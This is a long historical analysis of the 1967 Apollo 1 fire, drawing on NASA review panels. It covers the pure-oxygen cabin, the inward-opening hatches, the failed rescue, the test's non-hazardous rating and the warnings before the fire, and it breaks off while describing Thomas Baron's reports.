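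These are reasons for using oxygen at 5 psia, but NASA could not use that pressure on the pad. The outside air, at 14.7 psia, would have pushed inward on the cabin with a net pressure of almost 10 psi, and the designers had built the cabin to hold pressure in. A cabin filled only with oxygen therefore had to stay at roughly sea-level pressure until launch. As the rocket climbed, the cabin would vent gas until it reached about 5 psia, with the crew already in the atmosphere they would use in orbit.

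Starting with air would have been more awkward, because when a cabin full of sea-level air vents down to 5 psia, its oxygen pressure falls to about 1 psia, too little to keep a crew conscious for long. The astronauts would have had to rely on their sealed suits until the spacecraft replaced the air with oxygen.

According to NASA's history, Faget said that engineers used oxygen above normal pressure on the pad to check the cabin for leaks, which is why the cabin was at 16.7 psia rather than 14.7. The permitted leak was no more than 0.2 pound of oxygen an hour. The extra pressure was a minor part of the hazard, because pure oxygen at sea-level pressure would still have had 4.7 times the oxygen pressure of air.

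It is less clear what the rehearsal gained from the oxygen. Engineers wanted to test the systems together in conditions close to flight, which included the cabin atmosphere. But the electrical checks did not depend on that atmosphere, and engineers had just run the plugs-in test in air.

### The case for a second gas

NASA's Review Board accepted that mixing a large proportion of nitrogen or helium with the oxygen would undoubtedly reduce the risk of fire significantly. NAA had already proposed in 1963 that NASA authorise it to study diluting the oxygen with an inert gas.

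The Board nevertheless did not ask NASA to put a second gas in the spacecraft. It saw no obvious advantage of either nitrogen or helium over the other, and it thought the technology for keeping a mixture at the right proportions was far from fully developed. A two-gas system would also bring its own operational problems, and the Board wanted reliable solutions to them first, so that the change would lower the total risk. It recommended further study, particularly of how to detect and control the gases.

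The Board based this on a principle it applied to fire protection in general. Once a spacecraft has left Earth, its crew depend on it completely, so a measure against fire must not introduce another serious danger. Thompson later wrote that research by NASA's Office of Advanced Research and Technology had given the Board a great deal of confidence in its position.

Arithmetic supports the Board's caution about flight. If a crew need 3.1 psia of oxygen and the cabin holds 5 psia, nitrogen can make up at most 1.9 psia, or 38 per cent of the gas, compared with about 78 per cent in air. Nitrogen could therefore give the cabin only part of the protection it gives an ordinary room. A larger share of nitrogen would require a higher pressure and a stronger structure.

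The same trade-off gives a different result on the pad, where the cabin had to be near sea-level pressure in any case, so nitrogen could have supplied most of that pressure without adding any load on the walls. The crew were breathing from the separate suit loop, and engineers on the ground could have monitored the gas around them. The Board found that the actual conditions were "extremely hazardous", but the remedy it proposed was to restrict the combustibles and test the result in a full-scale mock-up.

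NAA went further in its memorandum and recommended that NASA study using air in the cabin on the launch pad, but it warned about suit design and the need to refill the cabin with oxygen in orbit. These were difficulties for a launch but would not have prevented a rehearsal in air. NASA later adopted a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen for the pad and kept pure oxygen for orbit.

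## Why could the crew not get out or be rescued?

The crew's only way out was through three hatches, one outside another, and the cabin pressure held the innermost one shut until the cabin burst. Even without that pressure, they would have needed at least 40 seconds to remove all three, but the atmosphere became lethal about 25 seconds after their first call. The technicians outside took about five minutes to open the hatches, working by touch in thick smoke.

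### The three hatches

The inner hatch sealed the cabin and carried part of the cabin's structural load. To open it from inside, an astronaut turned a wrench through about 220 degrees, which released six latches along the bottom edge. He then had to lift the hatch, which weighed about 55 pounds (25 kg), into the cabin and find room for it on the floor.

The middle hatch was part of the heat shield that protected the spacecraft on its return to Earth, and the crew had to pull a cable to release it. The outermost hatch was part of the boost protective cover, a shell that shielded the Command Module during launch and came away before orbit. To release that hatch, an astronaut had to strike a plunger that ran through the middle hatch. The crew then had to push both hatches outward.

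To escape, White was to keep his harness fastened and reach high over his left shoulder for the inner hatch's release handle. Grissom was to lower White's headrest out of the way and help him bring the hatch down to the floor. Chaffee, who was handling communications, was to help if needed. But they could not open the hatch until someone vented the excess cabin pressure.

### Why the inner hatch opened inward

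The Apollo hatch opened inward, so cabin pressure held it shut. In orbit, 5 psi of oxygen would press it against its frame with a force of about 6,000 pounds, which helped to keep the seal tight and prevented anyone from opening the hatch by accident. On an outward-opening hatch, the latches have to resist that force. The inward design had little disadvantage in space, where a crew must empty the cabin of gas before opening any hatch. On the ground, however, the crew could not leave until the pressures inside and outside were almost equal.

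The loss of Grissom's Mercury capsule could well be why Apollo's hatch had no explosives. Many accounts trace the hatch's design to that accident, but it does not explain why the hatch opened inward. After Grissom splashed down in July 1961, his capsule's explosively operated hatch blew off too early, and the capsule flooded and sank while he swam clear. According to *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter of *Moonport*, the hatches on both Mercury and Gemini opened outward. Gemini first carried astronauts in 1965, almost four years after the accident, so NASA evidently still accepted outward-opening hatches.

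The crew had no means of blowing the hatch open with explosives. Gary Propst, a technician watching the hatch window on a television monitor in the blockhouse, learned this only later and expected them to do it. *Tragedy and Recovery*, a chapter of *Chariots for Apollo*, describes him crying out to know why they did not.

### The force holding it shut

NASA's Panel 13, which reviewed the emergency arrangements on the ground, put the inner hatch's effective area at 1,200 square inches, equal to a square just under 35 inches (88 cm) on each side. The force on the hatch was this area multiplied by the difference between the inside and outside pressures.

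| Condition of the cabin | Excess pressure (psi) | Force on the hatch (pounds) | Equivalent weight (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vented for a normal exit | 0.1 | 120 | 0.05 |
| At the start of the fire | 2.0 | 2,400 | 1.1 |
| Just before rupture | 14.3 | 17,200 | 7.8 |

The last row uses the Board's minimum estimate of 29 psia for the pressure at rupture, so the true force may have been greater. White could not have moved the hatch even at the first call, before the fire had measurably raised the pressure, and two or three men pulling together could not have moved it either.

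### Why the vent valve could not help

The first step in the emergency procedure was to open a cabin relief valve. The valve was on a shelf above the equipment bay on Grissom's left, and NASA's Review Board found strong evidence that a wall of flame had kept him from reaching it. The Board's Panel 13 found no indication that the crew had been able to start venting the cabin, although James Gleaves, a technician on the access arm outside, heard gas escaping and assumed that Grissom had opened the valve.

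The Board estimated that opening the valve would have delayed the rupture by less than a second. The valve's effective opening was only 1.5 square inches, and in normal use it took about 18 seconds to lower the cabin pressure from 16.4 to 14.8 psia, an average of about 0.09 psi per second. In the last three seconds before the rupture, the fire was raising the pressure by at least 2 psi per second. Gas escapes faster at higher pressure, and by a rough calculation the valve might have released it five or six times as fast by then. The fire would still have been adding pressure several times faster than the valve could relieve it.

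The spacecraft had two much larger valves, each 19.5 square inches, for ventilating the cabin after it landed in the sea. The crew's written procedure did not include them. The valves were specified to work against an excess pressure of no more than 0.75 psi, although they had worked at 5 psi in demonstrations. On the pad, they opened into a closed compartment, and Panel 13 had no data on how quickly they would have vented the cabin. Breaking a window was a last resort that nobody had tried.

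### Ninety seconds against fifteen

Venting the cabin took 18 seconds, and the emergency manual allowed the crew another 60 to open the hatches and climb out, for a total of 78 seconds. *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* gives a minimum of 90 seconds for opening the hatches under routine conditions. The cabin burst 15 seconds after the first call, before the crew could have finished venting it.

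These exit times were also optimistic. Panel 13 based them on practice runs without the full flight equipment, and no crew in pressure suits had ever vented a cabin, removed all three flight hatches and climbed out in one continuous exercise. Grissom's crew had practised getting out eight times, four in ordinary clothes in a mock-up at Downey and four during training for a landing at sea, in suits but without the outermost hatch. The exercise planned for the end of the plugs-out test would have been their first in the actual spacecraft.

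Even without the excess cabin pressure that held the inward-opening hatch shut, which popular accounts mostly blame, the crew would have had too many things to unfasten to escape in time. Panel 13 put the minimum time for removing all three hatches from inside at 40 seconds, with the pressure already released. Its time from outside was 70 seconds. (Smithsonian magazine's *Apollo's Worst Day* gives 40 to 70 seconds for the inner hatch alone, but Panel 13's figures are for all three.) NASA later replaced the two innermost hatches with a single one that opened outward.

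### What the three men did

The crew had no fire detector or extinguisher. With their visors closed, they could not smell smoke in the cabin and had to rely on sight and touch. They seem to have started the exit procedure at once. Witnesses watching on television saw movement that suggested White was reaching for the hatch handle. Investigators found his harness buckle still fastened, as the procedure required, but the straps had burned through. The Board could not tell whether he had moved the handle, because the rescuers turned it when they unlatched the hatch from outside.

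Chaffee was on his couch with his harness undone. In a preliminary memorandum, Robert Seamans credited him with turning up the cabin lights and switching on the spacecraft's own batteries about nine seconds into the emergency. Grissom had released his harness and was on the cabin floor, with his head beneath Chaffee's headrest and his feet on his own couch. The Board thought he had probably left the couch to escape the first flames.

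Propst, unlike the other witnesses, remembered seeing the astronauts move for about two minutes before the flames hid them. Panel 12, which handled the 612 witness statements investigators collected, found nothing to support his timing. It also conflicts with the instruments, which recorded the burst within seconds. Propst probably saw what he described but misjudged how long it lasted, as people often do in an emergency.

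### The attempt from outside

When the call came over the loudspeakers, Donald Babbitt, the NAA pad leader in charge of the technicians, ordered them to start getting the crew out. Gleaves was already moving towards the White Room. As he stepped in, he saw a bright flash through the spacecraft's window and turned back. The cabin burst, and the pressure threw him against another technician, Jerry Hawkins. They struggled to open the door behind them, which they had to pull towards themselves.

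Flames shot from the Command Module onto the surrounding platform. Several people thought the module had exploded or was about to, and everyone on that level ran. Some reached the access arm, where there was fresh air, picked up a fire extinguisher and went back. The Board estimated that they began working on the hatches about one minute after the first call.

The launch escape rocket stood directly above the technicians, loaded with solid fuel, and the heat could have ignited it. "If it did, all of us were cooked," wrote Stephen Clemmons, one of the technicians, in an essay quoted by Smithsonian magazine. Another witness considered jumping from the tower, some 220 feet up, because he expected to die anyway, but he stayed and worked on the hatches.

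Smoke was the main obstacle. The White Room had no equipment to extract it, and the rescuers could see a few inches at best. Of the 80 gas masks on the levels around the spacecraft, 76 were for people handling rocket fuel, and their filters stopped toxic vapours but were of little use in dense smoke. The other four had smoke filters. The rescuers used 18 masks, including three with smoke filters. Some men could not make theirs work, and others went in without one.

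Hawkins put out two small fires in the White Room. Babbitt and Gleaves then worked on the outermost hatch, which was still unlatched but had jammed, probably because the fire and the rupture had bent it. They had to insert a special tool to grip it, and they needed the same tool for the other two hatches. A sturdier version existed for rescues, but it was in the White Room only when a trained rescue team was on duty.

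Gleaves, who had no mask, was choking by the time the first hatch came off. He remembered passing the tool to Hawkins as he left, but Hawkins could not say who had handed it to him. Hawkins, Clemmons and L. D. Reece removed the middle hatch fairly easily, and Reece carried it out and threw it on the platform. The three then unlatched the inner hatch, pushed it up to free it and tried to lower it to the cabin floor. It stuck partway, so they shoved it aside. Babbitt, Gleaves, Hawkins, Clemmons and Reece had opened the three hatches in relays, each going out repeatedly for air. Investigators later had the participants repeat their actions on a mock-up to establish who had done what, but warned that their account might still put someone in the wrong place.

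Heat and smoke poured out, but the rescuers saw no flames inside. Hawkins called to the crew and heard nothing. Gleaves shone a torch into the cabin and could see only the floodlights by the couches. They were a few inches away but looked to him like small candles in the distance. Babbitt went back to his headset and told the test conductor that he could not describe what he had seen. He was trying to convey that the crew were dead without announcing it to everyone on the channel.

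Babbitt reported 5 minutes 27 seconds after the first call. He thought this was within thirty seconds of the inner hatch opening, so the Board concluded that the hatch opened about five minutes after the call, or at 6:36 p.m. In practice runs, trained rescuers had removed the three hatches from outside in 70 seconds, with the cabin already vented. Babbitt's men, none of whom had trained to do this in an emergency, took roughly four minutes.

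The fire crew set out at about 6:32 and reached the spacecraft shortly before 6:40. From the road, the firemen had seen little smoke at the top of the tower, so they left their breathing packs on the truck and had to send for them. A fireman, James Burch, and a technician, Willis Medcalf, finally pulled the inner hatch out of the cabin. Three doctors arrived at about 6:45, also without breathing equipment, and confirmed that the astronauts were dead. Melted nylon had fused the suits to the cabin's furnishings. Removal of the bodies began at about 12:30 a.m., after investigators had photographed the cabin, and took about 90 minutes.

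### How the crew died

The three men died of asphyxia from inhaling toxic gases, with burns as a contributory cause. The suit loop protected them from these gases only while their suits were intact, and the fire burned through all three suits. Engineers in Houston had earlier held a flame to samples of similar suit fabric in pure oxygen at 14 psia. The fabric was not scorched after three seconds but was burning after five.

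The Board's medical analysis attributed the crew's loss of consciousness to a lack of oxygen in the heart muscle, which stopped the heart and cut off the brain's oxygen supply. Carbon monoxide contributes to such a lack of oxygen by binding to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The autopsies found carbon monoxide unevenly distributed in the bodies, which would fit a rapid failure of circulation. Smithsonian magazine reports that the men might have survived their burns.

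The doctors estimated that the crew lost consciousness between 15 and 30 seconds after the first suit failed. They could not give exact times because temperature, pressure and the mixture of gases were changing too fast. Grissom's suit had failed before the cabin burst at 6:31:19, so on this estimate all three men were unconscious by about 6:31:50. By 6:31:25 the cabin pressure had fallen to that of the outside air and no longer held the hatch shut. That left the men at most about 25 seconds, in a burning cabin, to open a hatch that took 40 seconds to open in good conditions.

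The crew's chance of being revived fell rapidly once they were unconscious, and the doctors judged that it was gone within four minutes. Resuscitation was impossible by the time the last hatch was opened at about 6:36.

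## Why was the test rated non-hazardous?

NASA rated tests as hazardous mainly based on the materials people would handle, such as propellant, explosives or high-pressure gas. The plugs-out test involved nothing that the rules clearly covered. Its rating also came from an earlier, uncrewed spacecraft, and nobody reconsidered it when engineers decided to seal three men in a cabin full of oxygen.

### What counted as hazardous

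NASA routinely rated a test hazardous if it involved a fuelled vehicle, hypergolic propellants (which ignite on contact with each other), cryogenic liquids such as liquid hydrogen, high-pressure tanks, live pyrotechnics or an altitude chamber. John Atkins, chief of the KSC Safety Office, gave similar examples of hazardous operations in a memorandum of 13 February 1967 to Panel 7, the Review Board's group on test procedures. His examples were propellant servicing, pressure testing, ordnance work, and operations with radioactive materials, toxic materials or hazardous gases.

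By these standards the plugs-out test looked fairly safe. The rocket carried no propellant. NASA's Panel 1 recorded that engineers had also left out the spacecraft's consumables, partly to avoid hazards, and had interrupted the circuits to its explosive devices. The cabin pressure was only a pound or two per square inch above the outside air pressure, far below the pressure in a storage tank. The launch pad also lacked the danger of an altitude chamber, where the spacecraft is surrounded by a near-vacuum that can kill the crew if a suit or cabin leaks.

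Two of the categories fit the test more closely than its rating suggests. A cautious reader might have counted the test as an operation with a hazardous gas, because the cabin was full of pure oxygen. Understandably, nobody applied that category to the cabin, since oxygen is not a fuel and the crew had to breathe it. The vehicle also carried live ordnance in its launch escape rocket, although, according to NASA's narrative of the accident, engineers had shorted the firing wires.

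The main danger came from the combination of oxygen, nylon, live wiring and closed hatches, all of which engineers worked with every day. None of them belonged on a list of exceptional materials, so someone checking the test against such a list, one item at a time, could pass them all. NAA had made a similar mistake when it tested the cabin's materials separately.

By the time of the fire, NASA had known for more than a year that its hazard criteria were unfinished. The Apollo Emergency Egress Working Group, which planned emergency exits from the spacecraft, first met at KSC on 18 November 1965. The minutes, which NASA reprinted after the fire, record a need to define the criteria for hazardous and emergency conditions, but the group left the matter to its next meeting. In 1967 Panel 13 found that the criteria for hazardous tests were still incomplete and that KSC had no reliable method of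 identifying all the hazards in a test.

### How a procedure reached a safety office

Panel 13 and Atkins described the route that a spacecraft test procedure was supposed to follow:

1. NAA's staff in Florida wrote an outline of every test they planned for a spacecraft at KSC.
2. NAA's own safety office read the outline and listed the operations it considered hazardous, using general guidelines from KSC.
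3. The safety offices of KSC and the Air Force Eastern Test Range, which was responsible for safety on the launch range, reviewed the outline and the list. They then issued a letter naming the procedures that would need their approval.
4. NAA's operations staff and engineers wrote the detailed procedures. If a procedure was on the list, NAA's safety office commented on the draft. KSC's spacecraft operations staff then approved it for publication.
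5. NAA sent five copies of each listed procedure to the KSC Safety Office. That office kept one, sent one to Bendix, a contractor, for comment, and forwarded three to the Air Force. The test could not begin until the KSC Safety Office had approved the procedure in writing, which it did only after the Air Force had agreed.

A procedure that was not on the list needed no approval from either government safety office. Its author was still responsible for identifying hazards and writing emergency instructions, but NASA's Panel 13 called the guidance for authors completely general and often vague. KSC also did not have to obtain a safety review from MSC in Houston, and MSC's flight crew directorate did not have to approve procedures, even for tests with astronauts aboard.

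Panel 13 also criticised how the system handled tests that were on the list. The safety offices gave official approval after NAA had published the procedure, when the plan was already settled. Engineers documented one-off tests on separate sheets and had to consult a safety office only if the sheet's author thought it necessary.

NASA's Panel 7 compared seven programmes and test sites and found that Martin, which built the Titan rocket, had its safety staff review every procedure for possible hazards. Apollo left much of that judgement to the engineers who ran the tests. A version of the Titan had launched the Gemini astronauts, so NASA could easily have found the stricter rule. At four of the seven sites, both safety and operations staff could declare a procedure hazardous, and at the other three only operations staff could. Under Martin's rule, a safety officer would have reviewed the plugs-out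 procedure, but an officer using the same list of dangerous materials could still have passed it.

### The precedent of Spacecraft 009

Atkins's memorandum explains why the plugs-out test did not go through this review. The procedure had been reviewed for an earlier spacecraft, 009, and classified as non-hazardous, so it did not need safety approval. After that, NAA had to resubmit the same type of procedure only if a change made the operation hazardous. NAA never submitted the Spacecraft 012 version to the KSC Safety Office for approval.

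Spacecraft 009 had flown a short suborbital test without a crew in February 1966. Atkins did not say what gas its cabin contained during the plugs-out test. But because nobody was aboard, the cabin did not need a breathable atmosphere and no one could be trapped inside, so a rating for that test could not show whether it was safe to seal three men in Spacecraft 012.

The early plans for Spacecraft 012 did not call for a sealed cabin either. They included a device to feed artificial pressure signals to the landing system's controller, which would have interfered with closing the hatch. The astronauts and the checkout team wanted a more realistic test. On 31 October 1966, after a technical study, the planners agreed to leave the device out. The crew could then board and run the whole test as they would on launch day, with the hatch closed and the cabin full of oxygen. NASA's Panel 7 called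 this a significant change in test philosophy.

The hazard ratings had also influenced the plan earlier. The crew had asked to practise their exit before the Countdown Demonstration, which NASA rated hazardous, because an unfuelled rocket seemed a safer place to learn. The only earlier such exercise for Apollo at Launch Complex 34 had been part of a countdown demonstration in August 1966. According to NASA's Panel 13, nobody had previously combined one with a plugs-out test. The panel added that the exercise required a suited crew in a closed cabin with pressurised oxygen. The crew's sensible request to practise without propellant therefore contributed to the fire risk they faced during the test.

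There was enough time for a safety review. The Air Force's range safety manual required at least 30 days to review a document. The planners decided on the closed hatch and oxygen 88 days before the test, and NAA published the approved procedure 45 days before. NASA's Panel 7 found no evidence that the decision had come too late to include in the procedure.

The rule for reopening a rating was flawed. Atkins wrote that the contractor was responsible for submitting hazardous procedures, so NAA would have had to recognise that the oxygen made the test hazardous before sending the procedure to the offices responsible for identifying hazards. If nobody at NAA considered the risk of fire, the test kept its old rating.

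Atkins wrote the memorandum 17 days after the accident, and he had an obvious interest in showing that NAA had not consulted his office. But Panel 7 accepted his account and found that the procedure had been handled by the normal methods. The memorandum does not entirely clear the Safety Office, because the office's own practice was to let a rating carry over from one spacecraft to the next. Atkins also wrote that such a procedure was not "again" submitted to KSC Safety, which implies that his staff had seen the version for Spacecraft 009.

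### The late revision and the unsigned list

Atkins complained that Apollo procedures regularly arrived late even when they needed approval. NAA had submitted some procedures leaving as little as two days for the safety review, and had published changes to approved procedures on the day of a test. He said NASA had repeatedly raised the problem with NAA and KSC's spacecraft operations staff.

The plugs-out procedure was also late. A revision issued on the evening of 26 January replaced 209 of its 275 pages. According to NASA's Panel 7, fewer than a quarter of the lines were different, and the rest were reprinted along with them. NAA was mainly updating the procedure to match newer documents, including a crew checklist and a launch countdown that had first appeared on 23 January. It also added lessons from the plugs-in test. Only about 1 per cent of the changes corrected technical errors. During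 the test, engineers wrote another 106 deviations from the procedure.

Panel 7 concluded that neither the revision nor the deviations were known to have contributed specifically to the accident, though it found that the late release had kept the test team from becoming adequately familiar with the procedure. That conclusion about the accident seems fair, because the closed hatch and the oxygen had been in the published procedure since December. Someone who read every new page on the evening of 26 January would have learned little about the danger.

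The revision shows how much a hazardous rating would have slowed the work. KSC's rules required the safety offices to approve revisions to any procedure they had reviewed. With a hazardous rating, NASA would have had to postpone the test or ask both offices to approve 209 pages overnight. The rating dated from Spacecraft 009, so nobody chose it to protect this schedule, but changing it in January would have delayed the work.

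Before a major test, NASA and NAA engineers drew up a constraints list of the work that had to be finished first. On 23 January they listed 55 items for the plugs-in and plugs-out tests together. Of these, 26 had to be finished before engineers switched on the spacecraft for the plugs-out test. The rules required NASA's test conductor to sign the list before the test began, but he did not, because new work over the next four days had made it incomplete. The engineers instead judged the spacecraft's readiness informally, one system at a time. They noted on a discrepancy record, the form for reporting faults, that they had switched on the power without a signed list.

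Panel 7 left another panel to decide whether any of the open work had contributed to the fire. NASA's Panel 6, which examined the spacecraft's records, criticised the system for not requiring anyone from quality control to approve a constraints list. These were failures of discipline, but the list covered work that somebody had already identified, so approval would not have led anyone to question the oxygen.

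### What was missing because of the rating

The written procedure for the plugs-out test did not identify any part of the test as hazardous. Its only emergency instructions were two pages on shutting off the spacecraft's electrical power. NASA's Panel 13 found no instructions elsewhere for a serious fire inside a spacecraft on the ground. The crew's checklist covered fire in flight, but those steps were unsuitable on the pad. The manual for hazardous exits covered only the last 30 minutes of a launch countdown or countdown demonstration, and dealt mainly with dangers outside the spacecraft.

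No fire or medical crew was standing by at Launch Complex 34. The Pad Egress Team, which had trained to remove the hatches and rescue astronauts, was waiting at the fire station because planners had scheduled it for the emergency exit exercise after the test. When the alarm came, the team set out in M113 armoured personnel carriers, which were much slower than the fire engines.

The regular firemen had not trained on the hatches. Their department expected the Pad Egress Team to open them at launches and hazardous tests. J. C. Mooney, an assistant fire chief and member of that team, was the only fireman who knew the Command Module's layout, and he reached the White Room after others had removed the last hatch. The technicians had no special protective clothing because the non-hazardous rating did not require it. Some wore nylon smocks, which they took off when they saw how close the flames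 were. Investigators found burns on several of the smocks, apparently from burning debris that the rupture had thrown out.

Some of the shortages had other causes. The water sprays on the spacecraft levels were out of service because workers were modifying the system. Panel 13 found no record of any general emergency drill at Launch Complex 34. A hazardous rating might not have corrected either problem.

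### Would a different rating have saved the crew?

A standby team would probably not have saved the three men. The cabin atmosphere became lethal in less than half the time trained rescuers needed to remove the hatches, and the rescuers would have faced the same flames and smoke as the technicians. NASA's Panel 13 doubted that any amount of emergency preparation would have prevented injury to the crew.

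The panel's statement is about injury, and it leaves open a small chance of revival. The untrained technicians opened the last hatch only a little after the doctors' limit for resuscitation. A trained team waiting beside the White Room with breathing equipment and the stronger hatch tool might have reached the crew within that limit. But NASA's own emergency plan was slower, since the manual for hazardous exits allowed ten minutes from the start of a rescue to the removal of an incapacitated crew. To have any real chance, the team would have needed better arrangements than NASA had planned for a launch countdown.

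Intervening before the test would have been more useful. A reviewer who asked in November what would happen if something caught fire in the closed cabin would have found power wiring, nylon netting, dense oxygen and a hatch that the crew could not open against the pressure. The remedy required no new equipment. Until 31 October the planners had not intended to close the hatch for this test, and engineers could have left air in the cabin, as they did for the plugs-in test. The crew could still have practised venting the cabin and removing the hatches.

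A hazardous rating might not have led anyone to ask about fire. Panel 13 found that nobody had considered a fire of this size a significant possibility "under any operational circumstances", which included the tests that NASA did rate hazardous. If NASA had rated the plugs-out test hazardous only because it had a crew, the safety offices would have checked it with the same incomplete criteria. They might have sent firemen and an ambulance to the pad but still left the oxygen in the cabin.

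NASA routinely rated altitude-chamber tests hazardous. During Spacecraft 012's chamber tests, before and between the low-pressure runs, the cabin held oxygen at above sea-level pressure four times, for one to two and a half hours each time. NASA's Panel 7 put the total at 6 hours 15 minutes, longer than the cabin had held oxygen on the pad before the fire. Whatever review those tests received did not stop NASA from using the same atmosphere again in January, and the hours without incident made that atmosphere seem more ordinary.

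Frank Borman's testimony to Congress, reported in *Moonport*, helps to explain this. He said that astronauts had the right to refuse to enter a spacecraft they thought unsafe, but that none of them "gave any serious consideration to a fire in the spacecraft". Their right to refuse could protect them only from dangers they had thought of. Borman cannot have been speaking for everyone in the programme, because a few people had raised the possibility of fire.

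Borman's testimony is valuable because he described what he and his colleagues had actually thought about, while the panels' evidence on this point is partly circular. Panel 7 concluded that all the participants had failed to realise how dangerous the test was, citing the lack of a safety review, emergency procedures, fire engines and ambulances. But these omissions could all have followed from the non-hazardous rating alone, whatever the participants privately believed.

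The Review Board found that the organisations responsible for the test "failed to identify it as being hazardous". According to *Moonport*, the KSC Safety Office regarded this finding as the key to the entire report. The office had good reason to, since its staff didn't have to approve the procedure because the test wasn't rated hazardous. But they also had no written criterion for objecting to oxygen in a closed cabin. Even if they had received the procedure, the crew's safety would have depended on one of them thinking of the fire risk unprompted.

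## What warnings came before the fire?

In the three years before the fire, people inside and outside NASA repeatedly criticised North American Aviation's work, and a few warned about fire in pure oxygen. None of the warnings in NASA's histories was about the plugs-out test. The closest was a September 1966 letter in which Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft at MSC, that a spacecraft could catch fire on the ground.

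| Date | Who gave the warning | Who received it | Hazard | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quality and management** | | | | |
| 19 December 1965 | Samuel Phillips, NASA | President of NAA | Delays, rising costs, poor workmanship | NAA made changes, and Phillips saw progress by April 1966 |
| 12 October 1966 | Samuel Phillips, NASA | Garrett Corporation | Failures of the Environmental Control Unit | Two replacement units by mid-December |
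| December 1966 to January 1967 | Thomas Baron, NAA inspector | KSC and NAA | Poor workmanship, broken rules | KSC interviewed him; NAA dismissed him |
| **Fire and materials** | | | | |
| 1964 | Emanuel Roth, Lovelace Foundation | NASA | Combustibles in pure oxygen | NASA kept pure oxygen and relied on limiting combustibles |
| 1964 | Frank Hendel, NAA | Readers of a technical journal | Fire on the launch pad | None recorded |
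| 19 August 1966 | Grissom's crew | Joseph Shea, MSC | Nylon netting and Velcro in the cabin | Shea ordered their removal, but much remained |
| 30 September 1966 | Hilliard Paige, General Electric | Joseph Shea, MSC | Spacecraft fires on the ground | Shea replied on 5 December |
| 4 January 1967 | Charles Berry, MSC medical director | MSC's deputy director | Hazardous materials in the spacecraft | None recorded |

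### The Phillips review

Phillips took a team that included Shea to NAA in November 1965 because the company was late and over budget on two contracts, one for the Command and Service Modules and one for the second stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that would launch the flights to the Moon. On 19 December he sent the findings, later called the *Phillips Report* (1965), to NAA's president, Leland Atwood. He wrote in the covering letter that he "could not find a substantive basis for confidence in future performance".

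Most of the findings concerned schedules, costs and management. The first spacecraft meant to carry a crew had been delayed by more than a year, even though NASA had revised the schedule several times and dropped seven items from the order. Each NAA department drew up its own schedule and budget, and these were not always compatible. Programme managers directly controlled less than half of the labour on their programmes. Phillips thought that NAA's space division would do better work with fewer people.

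Phillips was also dissatisfied with the quality of the work. NASA's inspectors were finding large numbers of faults that NAA's inspectors had missed, and many parts had to be reworked because of poor workmanship. Hardware was leaving the factory with thousands of hours of work still to do. He told NAA to finish the hardware before shipping it.

George Mueller, the head of NASA's crewed spaceflight programmes, wrote to Atwood the same day. He had "absolutely no confidence that future commitments will be met", and he doubted that NAA could have a spacecraft ready for AS-204 in October 1966. Neither man's letter mentions a cabin fire, the oxygen atmosphere or flammable materials, nor does the main text of the findings. Phillips worried that Apollo would be late and its hardware would not work.

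His team went back to NAA for a week in April 1966. He withdrew none of his conclusions but told Atwood that the company was moving in the right direction, according to *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*.

### The condition of Spacecraft 012

Four months later, NASA accepted Spacecraft 012 from NAA with much work unfinished, a practice Phillips had objected to. NAA had not completed 113 significant engineering orders when it delivered the spacecraft.

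In October 1966 C. H. Bolender, one of Mueller's officials, passed Phillips a higher count from KSC, summarised in Apollo Explorer's chronology *The Apollo Spacecraft*. It listed 164 open orders at shipment, although the accompanying paperwork seemed to identify only 126. By 24 September the total had reached 377. KSC estimated that NAA should have been able to identify about 150 of the 213 additional orders before NASA accepted the spacecraft. The lower figure of 113 may cover only the most important orders. But if KSC was right, NASA accepted the spacecraft without knowing how much work it still needed.

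North American Aviation sent Kennedy Space Center 623 engineering orders after delivering the spacecraft. As many technicians as could fit worked in the cabin, replacing equipment and making changes, and the test teams worked around the clock, stopping only for Christmas and New Year's Day. Between 16 and 22 September, the number of reported discrepancies rose from 80 to 152. One of the major problems was a short circuit in the radio command system.

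Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!* gives a far larger total of nearly 20,000 failures, errors and omissions in the spacecraft. A total like this is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate a missing signature from a damaged wire.

The Environmental Control Unit caused some of the longest delays. On 12 October Phillips complained about it to Mark Bradley, a vice president of the Garrett Corporation, whose AiResearch division made the unit. He called the trouble the latest in a long string of failures, and blamed them on inadequate development testing and poor workmanship. KSC technicians removed the first unit on 1 November and a second on 5 December, after the coolant leaks, and received a third on 16 December.

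Investigators later concluded that the fire had probably started near this unit. But Phillips had told Bradley that the unit could cause a major delay to the first flight, and Apollo Explorer's summary of his letter does not mention a danger to the crew.

### The astronauts' complaints and the lemon

Donald Slayton, who was in charge of the astronauts, told a House subcommittee in April 1967 that they had recommended 45 improvements to the Block I spacecraft, most of them minor. NAA had acted on 39 and was putting the other six into later spacecraft.

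One of those six was a new hatch. According to *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, the astronauts wanted it mainly so they could get out more easily for spacewalks and at the end of a flight. The request, which NAA and NASA put off, looks like a safety warning because a hatch that opened quickly might have given Grissom's crew a chance.

The best-known complaint is Grissom's lemon. According to NASA's *Chariots for Apollo*, he hung it on the crew's training simulator as a joke on Riley McCafferty, who worked on the simulator. The crew were frustrated because engineers could not keep the simulator up to date with all the changes to the spacecraft. In many popular versions of the story, Grissom hung the lemon on the spacecraft itself.

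NASA's notes to that history cite a November 1969 interview with McCafferty. He was the target of the joke, so he was well placed to know where the lemon had hung, though he was speaking almost three years later. The notes also cite two Houston newspaper articles about Grissom's dissatisfaction with the spacecraft, both published after his death. The lemon is good evidence that Grissom was annoyed by the constant changes, but not that he expected a fire.

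A similar story concerns Walter Schirra, who commanded the backup crew in the last altitude-chamber run. NASA's Review Board recorded that his crew were satisfied with the spacecraft. *Lost Moon* (1994), by Jeffrey Kluger and the astronaut James Lovell, says that Schirra was unhappy with it and warned Grissom and Shea, although he could not point to anything wrong. Both accounts may be partly true, since a man with no specific fault to report might well have called the test a success. However, *Lost Moon* was published 27 years after the fire, and even in its account Schirra did not name a hazard that engineers could have removed.

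### Thomas Baron's reports

Thomas Baron's warnings were more specific. He worked for NAA as a quality inspector at KSC from September 1965 until November 1966, when he took a leave of absence. He had kept notes on poor workmanship, dirty working areas, faulty installation, improper testing and unauthorised departures from instructions. In hospital in December, he told his roommate, Michael Mogilevsky, that he had documents showing defects in the heat shield, the cabling and the life-support systems. Mogilevsky, a technical writer at KSC, reported this to NASA's quality control staff on 16 December.

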